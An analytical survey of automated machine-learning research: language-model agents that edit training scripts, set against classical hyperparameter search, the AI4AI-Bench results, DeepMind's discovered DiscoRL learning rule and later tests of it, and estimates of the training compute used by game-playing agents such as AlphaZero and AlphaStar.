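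There are two reasons to doubt the count of 20 improvements. First, training the same script twice gives slightly different scores, so a loop that runs each change once can keep a change that only got a lucky score. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the scores differed only by random noise, a loop that keeps each new best score would still keep about six changes, because the nth change has a 1/(n + 1) chance of setting a record and these chances add up to about 6.1. Noise cannot account for the whole result, since 20 is well above six and the final model did train faster, but some of the 20 changes may do nothing. Second, the count comes from a single search, and another search might give a different result.

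The other doubt is that all 700 decisions used the same validation text, and each change was kept because it scored well on that text. After enough rounds, part of the measured gain is specific to that text and would not appear on another. The full training run is a partial check, since a change that only suited five-minute trials would probably not have shortened a run of nearly two hours. A fuller check would score the original and final scripts several times each on text not used in the search.

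### A comparison with older methods

An 11% saving from a language model is weak evidence that language models have an advantage if a simpler search would have found the same saving. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine search methods on autoresearch's task. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials. They ran every method three times with different random seeds, which gives some idea of how repeatable such searches are.

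Most of the methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates. Ferreira and colleagues extracted these automatically from named constants in Karpathy's script and set the permitted ranges by hand. Four of the methods were classical, including random search. TPE, which did best of the four, divides past trials into a good group and a bad group, estimates which settings are common in each, and proposes settings more typical of the good group. CMA-ES draws settings from a normal distribution centred on its current estimate of the best settings, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the draws that scored well.

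One of the language-model methods freely rewrote the training script, as autoresearch does. The hybrid, Centaur, ran CMA-ES, but on 30% of the trials it gave a language model the centre and shape of CMA-ES's sampling distribution and let the model replace CMA-ES's proposal. The table gives each method's best score in bits per byte, averaged over the three searches.

| Method | What it could change | Best score | Standard deviation |
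|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's script at the start | – | about 0.991 | – |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | any code | 0.9826 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| SMAC, another classical method | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
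| Hybrid with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Both TPE and Opus 4.6 improved on the starting script by nearly four times as much as random search did, so guided search clearly helps here. The two methods tied, since Opus 4.6's average is 0.0002 worse than TPE's, about a tenth of the difference that chance variation between searches would produce with three searches each. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that free code editing narrows the gap to the best classical method without closing it, which is too strong a conclusion for Opus 4.6.

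A tie is still a weak result for the language model, because TPE dates from 2011, uses no knowledge of neural networks and needs hardly any computation to generate a proposal. Ferreira and colleagues left the time that the language models spent writing out of the 24 hours, and counting that time would favour TPE. Opus 4.6 did have the advantage that nobody needed to list any settings or choose their ranges.

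The smaller language models had trouble learning from their own failures. A trial crashes when a setting makes the network too big for the GPU's memory. This happened in 56% of random trials and 11% of TPE trials. Two methods built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, although they had the full record of earlier crashes. Stronger models did better, and only 5% of the scripts Opus 4.6 wrote ran out of memory.

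The hybrid with Opus 4.6 was the best method, ahead of TPE by 0.0029. That is a little over twice the expected chance variation, which is decent but not conclusive evidence with three searches per method. In one hybrid search, CMA-ES proposed batches of 61 sequences, and the language model rounded this to 64, a size that GPUs handle more efficiently. It also chose a form of attention that needs less memory, and the trial set a new record. A numerical method would need many trials to learn this, if it could learn it at all. Over that whole search, though, the language model made 32% of the proposals and produced 25% of the records, so its proposals were no more likely to set a record than those of CMA-ES. When Ferreira and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B 80% of the trials, the hybrid's score worsened to 0.9902, hardly better than the starting script.

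The variation between searches also matters for interpreting Karpathy's result. The best CMA-ES search reached 0.9741 and the worst 0.9829, a difference of more than half of TPE's average improvement. For Opus 4.6 editing code, the standard deviation between searches is about a fifth of the average improvement. A single search of this kind can therefore do considerably better or worse than the method does on average.

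These results come from one small training script and the models available in early 2026. The comparison did not include the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released, but repeating it with them would take only a few GPU-weeks.

### What the agents change

Ferreira and colleagues measured scores but not which kinds of changes produced them. If language models mostly adjust learning rates and batch sizes, Irpan's limit still applies in practice, even though the models can change anything.

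Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that language model agents do more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments over 27 days to find a model that recognises collisions in dashcam videos. They chose among 108,000 combinations of pretrained image or video models, networks for processing the sequence of frames, loss functions and training settings, not counting settings that vary continuously. Li found that architecture accounted for 94% of the differences in score, and hyperparameters for 6%.

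The 94% figure describes the search space more than the agents. It means that scores differ a lot between architectures and little within each one, which could be true whoever picked the experiments. When Li checked a second set of videos using 31 experiments with random configurations, architecture still accounted for 75% of the differences. The 94% also depends on how often the agents tried each architecture, and it fell to 50% when each had the same number of experiments.

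Nearly all of the effect came from one decision, which was to use V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained on video, in place of models pretrained on still images. Among experiments that used it, the choice of network for processing the frames accounted for only 3.5% of the differences. V-JEPA 2 was one of six options in the space as Li defines it, so random choice would pick it about once in six tries. (The agents did step outside the initial space once, by joining three pretrained models together. The best of those designs came tenth.)

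People also contributed more to the result than you would guess from the experiment count. Over three days they fixed four bugs in the code around the agents, and the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One bug had caused the system to score 8,730 experiments on contaminated data. Others had made it ignore the agents' choices of loss function and of how to combine the frames, though the agents kept proposing values for both. Li also compares the agents with random search, reporting 0.985 for the agents and 0.965 for random search after 50 experiments, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a best score of 0.9245, so the comparison is weak evidence.

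Chi and colleagues designed their benchmark, published in August 2026, to separate changes in how a model learns from changes in how a training run goes. In each of its ten tasks, an agent gets the code of a real research project, such as one for fine-tuning a language model or removing unneeded weights from it, and has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm. The agent can test ideas as often as it likes on a proxy that takes little compute. Then its code trains a model from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent has never had access to scores the result. This addresses one doubt about autoresearch, because the agent can't choose changes by how well they happen to suit the final test.

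Chi and colleagues put all ten tasks on one scale. An uninformative model scores 0, the project's original code scores 0.1 in the same procedure, and a perfect result scores 1. They tested six language models with up to six settings for how much reasoning the model does, for a total of 29 configurations. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent failed to match the code it started from.

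The scale makes the agents look weaker than they are. A score of 1 on the fine-tuning task would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a competition programming set, which nobody could achieve in 12 hours. The proportion of attempts that beat the original code, somewhat over half, is easier to interpret.

A separate language model then sorted the changes. Of the 263 submissions whose changes it could classify, 141 altered only the run, such as its length, its hyperparameters or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through the loss, the update rule, the source of supervision or the data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Chi and colleagues caution that stronger models make such changes more often, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the changes alone.

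The high scores came from a few tasks. On four of the ten (fine-tuning, distillation, reward modelling and a task with molecular graphs), even Opus 5 averaged between 0.10 and 0.11, so it barely improved on the original code. Its highest averages came on a puzzle game, on image generation and on removing weights from a language model. Chi and colleagues describe what agents did on the first and last of these:

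- In a task with the puzzle game Sokoban, the original code used reinforcement learning and solved 17% of puzzles. Several agents had the model imitate optimal solutions instead, and it then solved all of them.
- In a task on removing 70% of a language model's weights, the original code removed them in one pass and stopped, which left a perplexity of 53.4. One agent trained the model again afterwards and brought this down to about 13.

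Each was a sensible idea that no list of hyperparameters would have contained, so these agents got past Irpan's limit. But the ideas were well known, and the circumstances were favourable. Optimal moves are easy to compute in Sokoban, but not in most tasks that people use reinforcement learning for. Retraining after removing weights is standard practice, and here it used more compute than the original procedure. The scores make both results look like stronger evidence than they are that machines can find better learning algorithms. The results are better evidence that an agent can read unfamiliar code and add an obvious missing step.

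Luck also affects these scores, because each configuration attempted each task only once. Opus 5 averaged 0.288 with medium reasoning and 0.190 with the second-highest setting. Most of that difference comes from the Sokoban task, where it scored 1 with medium reasoning and 0.144 with the higher setting.

### Better models, more trials or a wider search space

AutoML can now work on a wider range of tasks than it could during the architecture searches of 2016 to 2020. A single system can speed up a matrix routine, retune a training script and add a missing stage to a research project, with people supplying only the starting code and a way to score it. Its ability to improve well-tuned code has grown less. On the small language model, the best free code editor tied with a method from 2011.

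Better language models account for most of the improvement. Ferreira and colleagues ran the same code-editing loop with language models of different strengths. A model with 0.8 billion parameters reached a score of 0.9910 (lower is better), no improvement on the starting script. One with 27 billion parameters reached 0.9814, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. Gemini 3.1 Pro, though stronger than the 27-billion-parameter model, did no better. A better model helps most when it can change a lot. When the language model could only choose values for the 14 settings, going from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters made almost no difference (0.9908 and 0.9904).

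AI4AI-Bench found a similar pattern. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% with the least reasoning to 64% with the most, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. More reasoning costs more, but cost alone did not determine the ranking. A typical run through the ten tasks cost $181 with Opus 5 and $434 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second.

More trials have added much less. Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in any method after about 300 trials. Li fitted a curve to the best score after N experiments, using only those that ran after the last bug fix, and found that the gap to the best attainable score is proportional to N^−0.11. At that rate, halving the gap takes about 550 times as many experiments. The exact number is unreliable because of the problems with Li's scores, but a curve that flattens early fits what Ferreira and colleagues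 saw. It also counts against the idea that whoever can run the most trials will pull ahead.

The wider search space matters when the starting code lacks something important. In AI4AI-Bench, the large gains on Sokoban and on removing weights came from steps missing from the original code. On Karpathy's script, the hybrid got the best result, although it could change only the 14 settings. Karpathy had already made most of the large decisions well, much as earlier researchers had removed the bad designs from the small architecture spaces where random search did well. The leading laboratories' training code is probably more like Karpathy's script than like the project whose code omitted retraining.

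These searches also give large holders of compute less of an advantage than the 800-GPU search of 2016 did. Karpathy's and Ferreira's experiments needed one GPU at a time, and anyone can rent access to the language models that did best, although their owners can use new ones first. Large holders regain their advantage when each trial has to be large. Guo, Chawla and colleagues note in *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) that a single run with a model of 7 billion parameters or more takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so most groups can afford only a few. The best settings for a small model are also not always the best for a large one, which limits what researchers can learn from five-minute trials.

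Guo and colleagues try to get around this by training a language model on the results of experiments that use less compute, so that it learns how good settings change with size and can choose well for a large run in few attempts. The method needs a large record of past experiments. Theirs covers over a million GPU-hours, partly from public datasets, and includes models of up to 7 billion parameters. A laboratory that trains much larger models builds up such a record through its ordinary work and has little reason to publish it.

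## DiscoRL: a learning rule discovered from game-playing agents

A game-playing agent needs a rule for turning its experience into changes to its neural network, and people have written most of these rules by hand. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, estimates the future reward from each possible action. Its rule moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next state. PPO, a later algorithm that developers also use to train language models, makes well-rewarded actions more likely and limits how much the agent's behaviour can change at once.

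DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the experience of many agents in many games. It should be a favourable case for the conjecture, since compute supplies both the games and the search for a better rule. *disco rl*, the paper's project page (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), suggests that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms.

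### How the two loops work

In the inner loop, an agent plays a game and learns from it. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, the agent has five outputs. Three have fixed meanings: the policy π (the probability of each action), an estimate of each action's value, and an auxiliary prediction of the policy. The other two, y and z, are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The list y depends on what the agent observes, and z also depends on the action.

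The rule is a second network, the meta-network. Its input is a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and any signal that the game has ended. It works through the stretch from the end to the beginning, so the target for one moment can depend on what happened afterwards. For each moment it produces targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the agent changes its parameters θ to reduce

L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux,

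averaged over the stretch. D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and L_aux covers the value estimate and the auxiliary prediction, whose targets people designed. If π̂ gives an action a higher probability than π does, the agent becomes more likely to take it.

The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. The outer loop improves it. Many agents, each in its own game, learn by the same meta-network. After a number of updates, the system estimates how well they now play and adjusts the meta-network's parameters η along

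∇_η J ≈ average of (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J),

where J is an agent's total reward. The second factor gives the effect on the reward of a small change in the agent's parameters. The first gives the effect on those parameters of a small change in the rule. Their product shows how to change the rule so that agents trained by it score better. Once discovery ends, researchers freeze η and use the rule to train new agents from scratch.

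In DiscoRL, every agent contributes a direction of improvement for all the rule's parameters at once, whereas each candidate in the 2016 architecture search produced a single score. This makes a much larger search space practical. One of the finished rules has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, a version of the rule by the outside developer Asystemoffields.

People still designed the agent's architecture, its list of outputs, the form of the loss and the procedure for adjusting the meta-network, and they picked the games. They did not specify the content of y and z or how to compute the targets. According to the *Paper Notes*, the predictions often spike shortly before a large reward and carry information about how random the agent's future actions will be. Changing the later predictions also changes the earlier targets, so the discovered rule uses bootstrapping, the practice of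 learning one estimate from a later one, which DQN has built in.

### Results on games

Google DeepMind discovered two learning rules. Disco57 came from the 57 games of the standard Atari collection. Disco103 came from those games plus ProcGen (16 games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds). In the table, the information about which games each rule came from is from the project page, and the results are from the *Paper Notes*.

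| Games | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Used in discovery; beat published human-designed rules | Used in discovery; similar to Disco57 |
| ProcGen | New; beat published methods | Used in discovery; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | New; competitive | New; human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | New; third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest | New; better than Disco57 |
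| Sokoban | New | New; close to the best result, from MuZero |

Disco57's interquartile mean score on Atari (the mean of the middle half of results) was 13.86, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Google DeepMind had optimised the rule on those same games, so it could be specialised to Atari even though the agents started from scratch. The ProcGen and NetHack results are better evidence of how well the rule generalises, because it was not optimised on those games. On NetHack, Disco57 also used none of the game-specific rewards or hand-made subtasks that people often add.

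Oh and colleagues report that the rule also works for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than those used to discover it. Discovery was therefore a proxy task whose result carried over to a larger scale. ASI-Arch has not yet shown this for its network designs.

### What discovery cost

Disco57 used 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 64 hours, or 65,536 core-hours, with 128 agents learning in parallel. Disco103 used 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or 122,880 core-hours, with 206 agents. Google rates each core at about 60 trillion operations a second. If the cores ran at a third of that rate, as OpenAI assumed for the GPUs in the 2016 architecture search, Disco103 used roughly 100 petaflop/s-days, or three to five times as much compute as that search. This conversion is rough because reinforcement learning often leaves chips idle while the games run.

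Much of the compute and memory goes into calculating the factor ∇_η θ. The system has to work back through a series of agent updates, each of which is itself calculated from a gradient. The usual method stores all the intermediate results, which quickly fills memory. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) rearranged the calculation to avoid much of this storage. Changing only a few lines of code cut memory use more than tenfold in some set-ups, but saved at most 25% of the running time. Oh and colleagues list this among the techniques that made DiscoRL's scale possible. Human researchers found the improvement, and because they published it, small groups can use it too.

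The only figure available for comparing DiscoRL with hand design is the amount of game experience used. According to the *Paper Notes*, finding the best Disco57 rule took about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion steps over 57 games, which is equivalent to about three full experiments on each game. A researcher would need the same amount of experience to test three versions of a new algorithm once each on all 57 games. Most people who develop an algorithm by hand probably try far more than three versions, though they seldom record how many.

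Because of the outer loop, a step in discovery takes more calculation than a step in an ordinary experiment, so automated discovery needs more compute than the small amount that measure suggests. The figure also leaves out the work of developing the discovery procedure. Google DeepMind had published a predecessor in 2020, so DiscoRL drew on at least five years of human research, including any failed trial runs. The figure for training the Transformer likewise leaves out the work of developing it.

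### How the rule does in other hands

Researchers outside Google DeepMind have since tested Disco103, mostly on small tasks. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested what happens when a task changes partway through training by reversing the controls in Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN, with an average normalised score 0.516 higher after the switch.

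Disco103's lead came from the replay buffer, the store of past experience that an agent keeps learning from. When Luo gave DQN a buffer of the same capacity as Disco103's, DQN led by 0.090. When Luo emptied the buffer as the controls changed, DQN led by 0.315. DQN had been learning the old controls from old experience, so a comparison of the two algorithms in their default set-ups would have wrongly credited the discovered rule with the advantage.

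Luo found no advantage for Disco103 in exploration either. In DeepSea, an agent must make a long run of correct moves before it gets any reward. Disco103 and two human-designed algorithms, DQN and A2C, all solved the task in most runs up to a depth of 12 and became unreliable at greater depths.

Disco103's one real strength in these tests was coping with rewards of very different sizes. It keeps a memory from one update to the next, and it learned Catch well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When the memory was reset to zero after each update, it coped only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. Human designers usually have to deal with reward size explicitly, but here the discovery process produced a rule that handles it.

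Results are similarly mixed in tests with a second learner. When a partner is also learning, the game seems to change during training, which doesn't happen in single-player games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. In the kitchen game Overcooked, MAPPO agents scored 18.49 with the partners they had trained with but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, partly because they blocked each other less. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after short training, but Disco103 overtook it when both were trained for eight times as long.

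The team scores can mislead, though. In the short navigation runs, teams with a Disco103 agent improved by 1.066. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, it did slightly worse than before training. Much of the apparent progress came from the partner's learning.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) discovered a new rule for games where the players' interests partly conflict, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They added random noise to the rule's outputs during discovery and reinforced the changes that led to higher rewards, instead of working back through both players' learning. The 2016 architecture search updated its controller on the same principle. The new rule had the best average score in a tournament against established methods, including some that can see the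 opponent's strategy. Most of the games had only two actions per player, and the strategies were simple enough for a computer to calculate their value exactly, so the result is little evidence of how the rule would perform in large games.

### Other ways to find a rule

A neural rule with three-quarters of a million parameters is hard to understand and takes a lot of experience to train. Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared training a neural rule with several other approaches in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025). They had OpenAI's language model o3-mini write new rules as code, guided by the results of its earlier attempts. They also trained one neural rule to imitate another, and fitted short formulas to a neural rule's behaviour.

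The language model needed to test only tens of candidates, whereas the search that found Lion tested 30,000 programs. When the task was to replace one part of PPO's loss, the language model's rules did worse than the others on the training games but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. It also did best at writing a simple optimizer. But it usually failed when the optimizer had to use about 20 inputs, such as measures of how far training had progressed. Many of its programs produced errors, and it didn't find a way to use the extra inputs.

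It also needs a working algorithm to start from. Goldie and colleagues left it out of their test on Learned Policy Gradient, DiscoRL's predecessor, because no known algorithm had a suitable form. They concluded that training a neural rule, though slow, scales best to complicated rules.

Each method had only one discovery run, so luck may explain some of the differences. The language model's rule also had its learning rate tuned for each test game. However, o3-mini is much weaker than current models, and stronger models did much better at rewriting Karpathy's training script. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which a language model can write the whole update rule as a program, including any extra networks the rule needs. If such searches match neural rules, discovering learning rules will take much less compute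 than DiscoRL used.

### More compute or more varied games?

Oh and colleagues say that discovery improves with the number, variety and complexity of the games and with the total amount of experience. It matters for the conjecture which of these factors drives the improvement. A large laboratory can run the same discovery for longer if compute alone is enough, but somebody also has to supply new games if variety is the limit.

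DiscoRL's predecessor, Learned Policy Gradient, gives some evidence that varied training environments help. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes how this rule was learned from very simple environments, most of them small enough to write down as tables. The rule worked reasonably well on Atari, though not as well as A2C. It improved as the number of training environments grew. Environments with chains of decisions whose consequences arrive much later helped a lot, so a few well-chosen environments could make a big difference. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes a method that builds on this by choosing grid worlds where the current rule lags furthest behind a reference algorithm.

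Disco103 was trained on almost twice as many games as Disco57, with almost twice as much compute, which makes the two rules hard to compare. But compute per game was nearly equal, at about 1,150 core-hours for Disco57 and 1,190 for Disco103. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on games that neither rule was trained on. This is what one would expect if a greater variety of games improves transfer, but total compute could also have had an effect, since the additional games gave the meta-network more experience to learn from.

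In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026), an independent researcher, built games from random neural networks to try to get variety without human design. One network determines the next state after each action. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches a random strategy, and the other half is a random score for the next state. Gaspard kept 16 games in which learning clearly beat repeating simple patterns of actions, then ran DiscoRL's procedure on them with small agents.

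Discovery took 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57, and 616 GPU-hours. Gaspard then trained new agents on 26 games, using the GREMLIN rule, the same rule before any training, and DQN, and also compared the released Disco103. The results on the six games that people designed were as follows (higher is better):

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
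| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat its untrained version on all 26 games, so training on random games helped. It scored lower than DQN on all six games in the table and on all 16 games it had trained on. Its results also varied a lot between agents. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, but the other two scored 19 and 34, below the untrained rule.

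Disco103 itself beat DQN on only two of the six. This isn't a fair measure of Disco103, because Gaspard used small networks, gave them the Atari machine's memory instead of images, and trained for only 4 million steps. But it shows that a rule with record scores in one set-up can lose to a 2015 algorithm in another.

GREMLIN's failures are consistent with too little variety in its training games. On four new games from the same random generator, it covered 96% of the distance from random play to DQN. On the six human-designed games, it covered between 19% and 65% of the distance from the untrained rule to DQN. Every random game lasts exactly 128 steps and gives a reward at each one, so the rule had little practice with delayed rewards like those in Acrobot, where the agent must build up momentum before it can reach the goal. But the human-designed games may just be harder, and Gaspard notes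 that a longer discovery run might have helped. Two runs with ten times the steps, one on the same 16 games and one on 160, would help separate the effect of variety from that of a longer run.

On present evidence, discovery probably needs both varied games and compute. Variety seems to make a rule transfer, and compute limits how many games a laboratory can include. At roughly 1,200 core-hours per game, adding another hundred games would take about as much compute as the whole Disco103 run. A large laboratory can supply that more easily than a university can, but running the old games for longer wouldn't add variety.

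### What a small group can reproduce

Others can use the rule without repeating the discovery. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025), the documentation for its code, offers the trained parameters of Disco103 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. This let Luo and Gaspard test the rule and Asystemoffields convert it to a different programming framework. The *Paper Notes* mention pending patent applications, which may matter to companies.

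Repeating the discovery is much harder. Google DeepMind also released code for training a new rule, but it includes only one game, Catch, and the company doesn't plan to maintain it. A group that wanted its own Disco103 would have to connect 103 games, build a system to run hundreds of agents together, and find 122,880 core-hours. At an assumed price of $1 per core-hour, a single successful run would cost about $123,000. Some university groups could raise that once, but few could also afford the trial runs needed first. GREMLIN used eight shared GPUs for a little over three days, which is closer to what an individual can do, but its rule performed worse than DQN.

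As with the early architecture searches, a large company paid for the discovery and everyone else can use the result. If the next rule stays private, its owner would keep any advantage it brings, but the rule would not automatically reduce the compute needed for the following discovery. Disco103 trains game-playing agents, while the outer loop that produced it uses an optimisation method that people designed. For the gains to compound, a discovered rule would have to make the outer loop more efficient, or save enough compute in training agents to allow a better search.

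## How much compute game-playing agents have needed

In 2013 an early version of DQN learned to play an Atari game using about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute. Four years later, DeepMind used about 70 million times as much to train AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. Yet in 2019 a single programmer with fewer than 30 GPUs trained a Go program that beat one trained on 2,000 GPUs. The most compute used to train a game-playing agent has therefore risen, while the compute needed for a given result has fallen.

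### Two ways to estimate training compute

OpenAI's 2018 analysis estimates compute in two ways, one of which is counting operations. DQN's network needs about 2.5 million multiplications, each paired with an addition, to process one input, or 5 million FLOP. Learning from an input takes three times that, as with ResNet, and DQN made 5 million updates with 32 inputs each. The total is roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which OpenAI gives as 0.000027 petaflop/s-days.

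The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips actually reach. Papers rarely report utilisation, so OpenAI usually assumes 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. At 33% utilisation, that comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, compared with 0.0054 from counting operations.

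The two methods' estimates for game-playing agents can differ severalfold. Papers often don't make clear how many network evaluations the training games needed or what counts as one "TPU".

### Why playing costs more than learning

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely from self-play. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in a training game, the program runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves through a tree of possible moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The moves visited most often are usually better than the ones the network initially rated most probable, so the network is trained to predict the visit counts, along with the winner of the game. The improved network then guides later simulations.

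Generating training games therefore takes a great deal of compute. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report 21 million training games of Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. If a game lasts about 200 moves, with up to 800 network evaluations per move, self-play needed up to 3.4 trillion evaluations. The network learned from 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions. Learning from a position takes as much compute as three evaluations, so the learning was equivalent to 8.6 billion evaluations, about 400 times fewer than self-play. DeepMind accordingly used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

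In DQN, by contrast, playing adds only a per cent or two to the compute used for training, because choosing an action takes one evaluation of the network, while one update takes as much calculation as 96 evaluations.

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, didn't search ahead either, but the game was expensive to run. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that about 30% of the money went on the GPUs that updated the network. About twice as much went on playing the game, split evenly between GPUs that chose actions and processors that ran the game. The remaining 10% went on overheads.

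Training games are independent of each other, so a laboratory with thousands of chips can play them in parallel. DeepMind played its 21 million Go games in 34 hours. Extra chips are less useful for the learning itself. In small-scale tests of OpenAI Five's early training, processing eight times as much experience per update cut the number of updates needed to reach a given skill by a factor of about 2.5. This shortened training but used roughly three times the compute. Berner and colleagues suspect that the speed-up is larger later in training, when improvement is harder.

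### From DQN to MuZero

The table compares the compute used by seven well-known agents on one scale. I calculated some of the figures from reported hardware, and the figures cover different parts of the work.

| Agent | Year | Petaflop/s-days | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game | 2013 | 0.000027 | Learning only |
| AlphaGo, first version | 2015 | about 2 | Three training stages |
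| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about 1,860 | Self-play and learning |
| AlphaZero, Go | 2017 | 215–660 | Self-play only |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 770 ± 50 | Learning only |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 690–2,340 | Playing and learning |
| MuZero, one Atari game | 2019 | 0.8–3 | Self-play and learning |

DeepMind used 50 GPUs at each stage of training the first AlphaGo, according to its 2016 paper. The system spent about three weeks learning to imitate human experts, a day improving through self-play, and a week learning to judge positions. At 5 trillion operations a second per GPU and 33% utilisation, that comes to about 2 petaflop/s-days, not counting the games played to produce positions for the last stage.

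The AlphaGo Zero figure comes from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), which doesn't show the calculation. The figure is consistent with OpenAI's statement that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies a figure between 1,600 and 1,750.

For AlphaZero, chip time provides a check on the operation count. The network needs about 17 billion FLOP per evaluation, so 3.4 trillion evaluations come to 660 petaflop/s-days. The 5,000 self-play chips each have a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second, so 34 hours at the usual 33% utilisation gives 215 petaflop/s-days. Reaching 660 would have required every chip to run slightly above its peak speed the whole time. The operation count must therefore be too high, probably because some simulations reuse earlier evaluations or because many games end early.

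OpenAI Five's compute figure is too low by comparison because it leaves out the GPUs that chose actions. About as many GPUs chose actions as did the learning, so including them could nearly double the total. Berner and colleagues also say to take the figure "with a large grain of salt" because it excludes earlier runs that OpenAI abandoned.

MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero trained on each Atari game for 12 hours and 20 billion frames. DeepMind used 40 TPUs per game, which comes to 0.8 petaflop/s-days if "TPU" means a chip and about 3 if it means a board of four chips. All 57 Atari games together would take between 45 and 160 petaflop/s-days. DeepMind used about a thousand TPUs for Go, so MuZero did not reduce compute needs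 in general.

### AlphaStar: one training run, several estimates

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how much these estimates depend on small details. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 third-generation TPUs. Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, used a peak of 420 trillion operations a second per TPU and 33% utilisation:

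12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 420 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about 2,340 petaflop/s-days, somewhat more than AlphaGo Zero used. Robi Rahman, in a later comment on Lyzhov's post, corrected the figure to 6 × 10²² operations, or about 690 petaflop/s-days, saying that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards. The 420 trillion is indeed the speed of a four-chip board. A single chip reaches about 120 trillion, which gives Rahman's figure when used in the formula.

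I think Lyzhov's figure may be right after all. DeepMind's 2019 paper in *Nature* describes, for each agent, 16 eight-core devices that chose actions and one 128-core system that did the learning. That makes 256 cores, which matches 32 boards rather than 32 chips, since 32 chips have only 64 cores. The 33% utilisation is still a guess, and Lyzhov had no source for it.

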